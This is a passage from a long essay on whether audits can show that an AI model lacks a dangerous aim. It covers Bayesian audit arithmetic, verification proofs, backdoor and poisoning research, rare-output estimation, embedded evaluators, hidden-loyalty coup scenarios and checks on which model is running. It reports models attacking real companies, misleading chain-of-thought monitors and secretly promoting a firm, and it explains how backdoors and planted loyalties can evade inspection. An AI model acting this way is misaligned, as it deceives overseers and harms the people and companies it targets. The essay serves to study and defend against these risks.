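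Replaying an incident, which is impossible with a human, can also correct a favourable impression of a model. The research model had stopped attacking one company when it recognised that the company was real, which looked like good judgement. When the researchers replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also ran new automatic monitors on the old transcripts, including the chain of thought. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. A monitor that read activations might have been harder to mislead, but the autoencoder's weak results here give little reason to expect that.

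Anthropic had audited Mythos 5 before its release, with full access to its internals, but found no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Internal tools only let auditors read the activations a model produces in the situations they run it in, and nobody had thought to test Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was real.

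## Showing that a dangerous aim is absent

An auditor can show that a dangerous aim is present by finding it once, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would have found an aim that was there.

### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the value of a clean audit. It works with odds, here the chance that a model has a dangerous aim divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let m be the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that pass the audit, and F the false-positive rate, so that a share 1 − F of safe models pass. Then

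odds after a clean audit = odds before × m / (1 − F)

Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a model has a dangerous aim. Suppose also that the audit flags 10 per cent of safe models.

| Miss rate | The odds shrink to | Chance of a dangerous aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% of what they were | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

An audit that misses 90 per cent of dangerous models is worthless here, because dangerous and safe models pass it equally often. In the tests on planted behaviours, AI auditors' average miss rates ranged from about 40 per cent to well over 85 per cent, so the top two rows are closer to current practice than the bottom one.

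A 0.6 per cent risk might be acceptable in a system that drafts letters, but not in one that commands weapons. Reducing the risk from 10 per cent to one in a million would require a miss rate of about one in 123,000, far stricter than the 99.9 per cent reliability that Nanda already thought out of reach.

Low miss rates are also hard to establish. If an auditor finds the planted aim in all of 59 models, the result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent, because an auditor who misses 5 per cent of planted aims would find all 59 about one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing in the same way that the miss rate is no higher than one in 123,000 would take about 370,000 models, with aims different enough to count as separate trials.

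### Why the miss rate for unplanned aims is unknown

Even 370,000 successes would establish the miss rate only for the kinds of aim that researchers plant. Pollsters can generalise from a sample because they choose voters at random, but nobody can randomly sample the dangerous aims that training might produce by accident. To do so, researchers would have to draw from a collection that included the models whose dangerous aims auditors had missed, and nobody knows which models those are.

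The unfamiliar aims can easily dominate the result. Suppose 80 per cent of dangerous aims resemble the planted ones, and the audit misses 5 per cent of these but 90 per cent of the rest. The overall miss rate is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

and a clean audit leaves a 2.6 per cent chance of a dangerous aim instead of 0.6 per cent. Perfecting the audit on planted aims would lower the miss rate only from 22 to 18 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, and nobody has a good way to replace it with a measurement.

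Models can also be made to evade monitors that read their internals, and a monitor's miss rate on models that don't evade it is a poor guide to its miss rate on models that do.

### Proving a property for every input

A proof that a network never behaves in some way would avoid the problem, because the proof's miss rate for that behaviour would be zero. Testing cannot provide such a proof, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that someone who can only send inputs may have to try nearly all of them, since the behaviour might appear only on the last one. Access to the weights makes it possible to reason about many inputs at once.

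Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for networks made of on-off units. Such a unit computes max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). Once it is settled which units are on, the whole network reduces to simple sums, which standard methods can check quickly. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two units:

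h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
output = h₁ + h₂

To prove that the output never exceeds 1, it is enough to check four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x above 0 | x, at most 1 |
| Off | On | x below 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | n/a |

Four checks cover infinitely many inputs, but each extra unit doubles the maximum number of cases to check. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, which means up to 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

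Katz and colleagues wrote a program that decides whether a unit is on only when it has to, which often lets it skip most of the cases. They used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. As in auditing, it is easier to prove a violation than to prove there is none. Anyone who finds an input that breaks the rule can hand it over, and others need only run the network once to check it. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for every network, that no such input exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to networks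 with a single layer, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), fills a gap in an earlier proof.

Language models are transformers, a more complicated design, and verifying them can be harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers that accept or reject a text, and proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ᴺ as the model's size N grows. One reason is that a small transformer can count so high that the shortest text it accepts is extremely long. The result is less worrying for real models, because they limit the length of prompts and so could never receive a trigger that long, but all the prompts within the limit would still have to be checked.

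These results describe the worst case, and verification programs often do much better on networks that people use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven programs that competed on up to 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, since a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. The report still describes verifying neural networks as an open problem.

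Even with faster programs, someone would first have to write the property as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs. A typical condition in this field is that a picture of a 7 must still be classified as a 7 after small changes to its pixels. Nobody knows how to write "this model does not want power" in that form. A developer could in principle prove that a model never outputs a particular command, but the model could still pursue a dangerous aim through outputs that each look harmless.

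### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Instead of seeking a proof, an auditor might look for signs that something is wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is infeasible for some networks, even with access to the weights. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The model works as the bank expects on ordinary applications.

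The study contains several constructions, and only some of them defeat an inspector who has the weights.

| Construction | Networks it covers | Unproven assumption | What no efficient inspector can do without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden check for a digital signature | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Detect the backdoor by sending inputs, or find an input that triggers it even with the weights |
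| Rigged random numbers, cosine units | One hidden layer, with random weights leading into it | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points, are hard in the worst case | Detect the backdoor, even with the weights and training data |
| Rigged random numbers, on-off units | One hidden layer of random units | Finding a faint pattern planted in random data is hard on average | Detect the backdoor, even with the weights |

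The signature construction works on any classifier, but an inspector who reads the weights may notice the signature check. That would be enough to reject the model, even if the inspector could never find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Only the constructions with rigged random numbers threaten the white-box argument. Their networks start with a layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method exactly, except that the "random" weights contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving one of the hard problems in the table. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers also relies on the lattice problems.

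Therefore, if the assumptions hold, no inspection method can certify every possible network. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks with undetectable backdoors. In the construction, somebody plants the backdoor deliberately and keeps the key. The networks have one hidden layer, whereas language models have many more, and their developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent.

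*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that the result carries over. Many attackers can't change the weights or the random numbers, and can only add training examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. Kaneko considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on such examples. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

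Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than guessing.

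An accidental aim has no attacker with a secret key, so it seems unlikely to have cryptographic protection. But in the proof, the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, while an auditor looking for an aim that has never appeared in the model's behaviour has none. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender generated examples from the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger required up to about eight pieces of text to appear together, and mostly failed when it required ten. Even in this experiment, the defender knew which bad output to look for.

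The bank can also disarm a backdoor without finding it. If the bank supplies the random numbers used in training and requires a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training method, the company cannot rig those numbers. The bank could also run each application through the model several times, adding different random noise each time, and average the answers. This cancels out any alteration much smaller than the noise, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger alterations. These defences belong to the reshaping side of the white-box argument because they make a model safer without revealing whether it was dangerous.

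### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most networks were not built to defeat inspection, so understanding one may make it easier to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tried this on very small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four per list, someone could measure the model's accuracy exactly by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists.

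An explanation can shorten the work. Suppose the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. A program can compare the 64 × 64 pairs to check that attention rises with the size of the number, and it can check that the model copies each number correctly. It then calculates an accuracy the model is certain to reach. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), better explanations lead to guarantees that are closer to the model's true accuracy and take less computing to prove. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the program checks everything it relies on.

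Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors that add up and have no pattern an explanation could capture. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which shifts the model's score by 0.01 up or down. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 10. If the right answer scores 2 higher than the wrong one, the model is almost certainly correct, but the proof fails.

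Even a successful proof of this kind may not be enough for an auditor. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent accuracy over 16.8 million lists allows mistakes on nearly 17,000 of them, and those could include a hidden trigger.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, works mainly on such estimates. Its researchers want to calculate how often a model will do something terrible, even if the behavior is too rare to appear in any test.

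In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose single tokens that small language models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One approach was to make the rare event common and correct for this afterwards. Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs, so 65,536 runs will probably not produce it. If researchers change the mix of inputs so that the output becomes 10,000 times more common, they will see it about 655 times. They then count each occurrence as one ten-thousandth, which gives the right rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find which inputs to make more common.

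Another approach needs no example of the rare output. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. Some of these may produce the rare output even if no actual run did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

Changing the mix of inputs gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the output, so it would fail if the trigger were well hidden. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each of which can be estimated without many runs. If one input in ten moves the model part of the way towards the bad output, one in ten of those moves it closer, and so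 on for eight stages, the probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which the center released in May 2026, describes a method that runs no inputs at all. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate the distribution of activations in each layer. In some tests it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computing. It did especially well on rare events, sometimes coming within 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure.

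The guarantees weaken as the methods move from narrow properties to general behaviour, and the networks are all much smaller than commercial models.

| Work | Networks | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Trained, 300 on-off units | Proof that a stated property holds for every input in a range |
| Gross and colleagues | Trained, one-layer transformers on a toy task | Proof of a minimum accuracy |
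| Wu and Hilton | Trained transformers with 1, 2 or 4 layers of width 512 | Estimates for single tokens, with no guarantee |
| Wu and colleagues | Untrained, tested with 4 hidden layers of width 256 | Estimates proved accurate on average over random networks, if they are wide enough |

The networks in the last row are untrained, which is a serious limitation because a network with random weights has no aims. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the patterns its method ignores can become much more important once a network is trained. *AlgZoo*, which presents the center's collection of small trained models, says that merely matching the accuracy of sampling on one with only 432 weights would be "a major research breakthrough".

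The Alignment Research Center's hopes depend on finding structure in trained networks. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

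This estimate is reliable only if the three conditions really are independent. If a secret password met all three at once and appeared in one input in a billion, the true risk would be about a billion times higher than the estimate. A model with a hidden aim may well contain a common cause like this. The center therefore wants its methods to deduce independence from the network's structure, and never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what people have seen. An algorithm rather than a person would use the explanations, so they could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. This would partly remove the need for human understanding, but people would have to trust the algorithm.

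*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* expresses doubt that a search for explanations would reliably reveal scheming. Scheming may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. In a later comment there, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the center had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

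The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also addresses deliberate concealment. It notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If someone did this to a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. The center therefore proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each structure as it forms.

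Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in August, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he sees about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He says nobody can currently even predict from GPT-5.6's internals how often it will solve simple mathematics problems.

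### Whether a person could meet the same standard

Nobody could prove that a person has no dangerous aim. A general has no weights from which researchers could calculate what he or she would do in every situation, and researchers can't plant a treacherous aim in volunteers to see how often vetting misses it. Security agencies don't know what share of spies they miss because they can count only the ones they have caught. AI developers don't know their miss rate for unplanned aims for much the same reason. Since humans would also fail a standard of proof, the theorems about networks don't make AI less verifiable than people.

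People do have an advantage in the prior odds, which are the odds Bayes' rule starts from before anyone is tested. There are long records of how soldiers, officials and bank managers behave in their jobs, and known serious betrayals are rare. A new kind of AI system has no such history.

The National Research Council's hypothetical spy-screening example shows how much the starting probability can matter. One employee in 1,000 was a spy, and passing the sensitive polygraph test divided the odds of being one by about four, leaving a risk of one in 4,200. Passing an AI audit with a 5 per cent miss rate and a 10 per cent false-positive rate divides the odds of a dangerous aim by 18, so the audit is a much better test. But if the chance of a dangerous aim was 10 per cent to begin with, about one in 160 of the AIs that pass would still have one. An employee who passed the weaker test would therefore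 be about 26 times less likely to be dangerous than an AI that passed the audit.

Both starting figures are assumptions, and different ones could reverse the result. If only one AI in 1,000 had a dangerous aim, the same audit would leave a risk of about one in 18,000, well below the employee's. But if the audit missed 50 per cent of dangerous AIs, it would cut the odds of a dangerous aim by less than half, and the polygraph would also be the better test, unless the spies had learned to beat it.

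AI audits can improve much more than the vetting of people can. Researchers can plant more varied aims in models, measure how many an audit misses and try again with a better method. Developers can also record a model's training from the start, or choose designs that are easier to prove things about, even if those designs perform somewhat worse.

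## Who gets the assurance, and for which system

An audit that finds no dangerous aim reassures the developer who ran it, but most people who depend on the model have only the developer's word for the result. A bank's customers, a court hearing a claim for damages and a rival government all need evidence they can trust without relying on the developer, and that evidence has to be about the model that is actually running.

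A clean audit report can give an outsider much less assurance than it gives someone who knows that the developer did not plant a dangerous aim. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI models, 900 are safe, 80 have acquired a dangerous aim by accident and 20 have one because their developers planted it. Audits miss 5 per cent of the accidental aims and flag 10 per cent of the safe models, and every developer who planted an aim reports a clean result. Clean reports therefore cover 810 safe models, 4 with accidental aims and 20 with planted ones, or 834 in total. Someone who knows for certain that the developer planted nothing can exclude the 20, so the chance of a dangerous aim is 4 in 814, or 0.5 per cent. An outsider cannot exclude them, so the chance is 24 in 834, or 2.9 per cent. Even if the audits caught every accidental aim, the outsider's figure would fall only to 2.4 per cent, and reducing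 it further would require evidence that the developer does not control.

### Levels of access

How much outsiders can find out about an AI system depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, read outputs, and search for prompts that cause bad behaviour |
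| Grey-box | Also use some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word |
| De facto white-box | Also compute gradients, study activations and finetune the model, without being able to copy its weights |
| White-box | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, methods, documents and the developer's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor could read all the training data without sending the model a prompt, or have the weights and know nothing about how the developer produced them.

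Developers' most serious objection to white-box access is that an auditor might leak or steal a very expensive model. De facto white-box access addresses this by having the auditor run experiments on computers the developer controls. The auditor gives up only the ability to take the weights away.

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer who knows which questions a black-box auditor will ask can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. They also point out that companies have lobbied for black-box audits. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

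Later experiments support the case for access to training data more strongly than the case for access to internals. Reading activations hardly helped the auditor of the 56 models with planted behaviours, whereas all three teams that succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 contest had the training data. An outside auditor with only the weights could not have confirmed why Claude answered in Russian, either.

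In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), Tlaie and Farrell liken black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. They thought evaluators should ideally work on the developer's premises, but that this was unfeasible at the time. Nineteen months later, a team of outside evaluators had desks at Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some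 of it would help malicious actors or competitors. METR's staff are therefore meant to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive details. This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it did not do so or redact anything.

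Redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the extent of these redactions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

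Readers of that assessment know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. A study of a model's aims might need fewer redactions than a study of how fast research is progressing, although training details are trade secrets too.

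Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, describes its arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the conditions for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

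| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
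| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals | It will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved copies from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, their full chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI may ask for redactions |

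Goodfire's job is closest to the kind of checking the white-box argument describes, since its researchers will analyse the models' internals. But they are writing mainly for people at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The public will learn more from the other three, who rely largely on what the models did and wrote.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have access for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. In return, Transluce may report every request and whether OpenAI refused it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

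The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce may examine at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will hear only about models OpenAI has released.

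Talking to employees is also harder than the promise suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These restrictions would matter most if someone at a company had tampered with a model, since a colleague who noticed might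 be the best witness.

Some critics doubt that any voluntary arrangement can provide adequate assurance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, which gave up the veto. But the comparison with banks still fails on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

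Evaluators who can say what a company withheld are still much more useful than evaluators who can't. For example, if a company withholds the records of one training run and the evaluators say so, a government can refuse to buy the resulting model.

### Open weights and open data

A developer can avoid having to choose a trusted evaluator by publishing the weights. A court can then appoint its own expert, and two governments that distrust each other can examine the same weights separately. Outside examination of this kind already happens on a small scale. Cammarata, at the American company Goodfire, studied the neurons of the Chinese model Qwen3-32B without needing anyone's permission.

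Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need more than a model's weights to reproduce results and test claims about safety. They also need its training data, code and saved copies from various stages of training, all of which Ai2, a non-profit, publishes for its Olmo models. In one example, researchers used Olmo 3's data and saved copies to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make a model look more capable than it is. Someone who had only the finished weights could easily mistake the model's high score for real ability. Ai2 has an obvious interest in concluding that weights are not enough, but the example supports that conclusion.

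The same reasoning applies to aims. A model that favours one company may have learned to do so from ordinary news coverage, or someone may have added documents to its training data to produce that preference. The two models might look similar inside, but someone with access to the training data could tell them apart.

However, nobody can read all the data. Reading 5 trillion tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 28,000 years. Search tools such as Ai2's infini-gram can find a phrase in seconds, but an auditor has to know what to search for. The set of planted documents may also be tiny. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13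 billion weights. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than being secretly loyal to someone, which might take more documents, but even 100 times as many would be very hard to notice.

Publishing weights also lets anyone change them. A company can download an open model, alter it and offer it under the original name. Its customers would then be relying on inspections of a different model.

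### Hidden loyalties

Belrose expected training to remove secret plans, but the same training can also install them if it rewards a model for serving one person and hiding it. Sheshadri and colleagues' models that favoured Russia's interests or Anthropic's researchers are small examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some kinds of network, a planted backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the weights.

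*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the leader of an AI company might build systems that are secretly loyal to that leader, then sell them to the armed forces. Military robots with this hidden loyalty could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. If AI systems also do most of the work of building their successors, loyal systems could pass the loyalty on, and very few people would need to know.

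Coups have traditionally needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose a plot requires bribing or threatening 20 officials, each with a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If the same plot needs only three engineers to retrain a model, the chance is about 73 per cent (0.9³), and thousands of copies of the model would then be loyal to the plotters.

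Officials are also easier to corrupt than a model in some ways. They have debts and families, and their loyalty can change overnight without leaving a record. A model's weights change only if someone changes the file. A company can log every change, require several people to approve it, and keep old versions for comparison. These precautions protect well against a rogue employee or a thief, but less well against the people who run the company, who can approve the change and edit the log.

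This is why the ability to reshape a model, which Pope and Belrose saw as a source of safety, can look to a customer like a threat. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

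The government's argument concerns what Anthropic might do to Claude next year, so it works even if the company has never tampered with anything, and even a thorough inspection of today's Claude would not settle it. A military customer could insist on a fixed copy that runs on its own computers. That copy would then miss the developer's later corrections, and the power to retrain the model would pass to the military. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were just as worried about that outcome, since a head of government with an obedient AI army would no longer need soldiers' consent.

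They recommend audits for secret loyalties, more oversight of AI projects, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Another precaution would be to require the developer, the customer and an outside body to each approve any change to a model before it takes effect. This would slow down urgent repairs, but a weapons system probably shouldn't be changed that quickly.

### The same weights in different systems

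An AI system can change even if its weights don't. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Inspecting Grok's weights the week before would have given no warning of this.

Tools matter as much. A setup mistake that gave Claude internet access turned hacking exercises into attacks on real companies. Many systems also keep a memory, usually notes from earlier sessions that the model reads at the start of the next. A note can contain a mistake, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. Agents also affect one another, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face together.

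Systems with the same weights can have different safeguards. An audit of Mythos 5.2 also covers the weights of Fable 5.2, but not how Fable behaves with its extra safeguards. If a developer has 1,000 business customers who each write their own instructions and connect their own tools, 1,000 different systems are running on one set of weights.

Tlaie and Farrell argue that evaluators who can examine a model's internals may find harmful capabilities regardless of how the model is deployed. This is plausible for capabilities, since a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon is present wherever it runs, but less so for conduct. The model that secretly promoted Bird Labs, for example, did so only for business customers. Apollo Research similarly argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where the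 model runs.

Human officials also behave differently in different jobs, but an AI system's instructions, memories and collaborators can all be replaced between one sentence and the next. An auditor therefore has to examine the model together with all of these, and repeat at least part of the examination when any of them changes.

### Checking which model is running

Customers also need to know that the model answering them is the one the auditors examined. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor can publish the hash of the inspected weights, and anyone who has the file can compute its hash and compare the two.

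Customers of a commercial service don't have the model file, so they need proof of what the company's computers have loaded. Some processors can provide it by calculating the file's hash and signing it with a secret key built into the hardware. This is fast enough for everyday use, but customers have to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the company running the model has.

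Another approach is to test the answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin repeatedly sent the same prompts to commercial services and to trusted copies of the same open models, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In results published in 2025, answers from 11 of 31 services differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had released. The likely reasons are innocent, such as compressing the model to save money, but customers of those services had not received exactly the model they had asked for.

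Adam Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison much more sensitive in *DiFR* (November 2025). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number determines which one it writes. If the company reveals the seed that generated the random numbers, a checker with a trusted copy of the model can recalculate what each token should have been. Small rounding differences between computers cause occasional mismatches, so the checker looks for more mismatches than rounding would cause. For example, if rounding changed one token in 200 and a substituted model changed one in 20, a 300-token answer would contain about 1.5 mismatches with the original model and 15 with the substitute.

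With this method, the researchers could tell a heavily compressed model from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. When the company also supplied a short summary of the model's activations, two tokens were enough. This practical use of white-box access doesn't require anyone to understand the activations. A model retrained to have a hidden loyalty might be harder to detect, though, because its ordinary answers could be almost unchanged.

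The checker also needs a copy of the weights. For closed models, the checker must therefore be a trusted third party or an evaluator working on the developer's premises. Cryptographers can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an answer came from the weights with a particular hash without revealing the weights. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for a chatbot, but might be acceptable for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner.

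Spot checks can easily miss rare substitutions. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations and sends 100 of them to a different model. A checker who examines 10,000 conversations at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the 100 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The checker could do better by examining every conversation of the kind that matters most, such as those with a defence ministry.

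### Systems that go on learning

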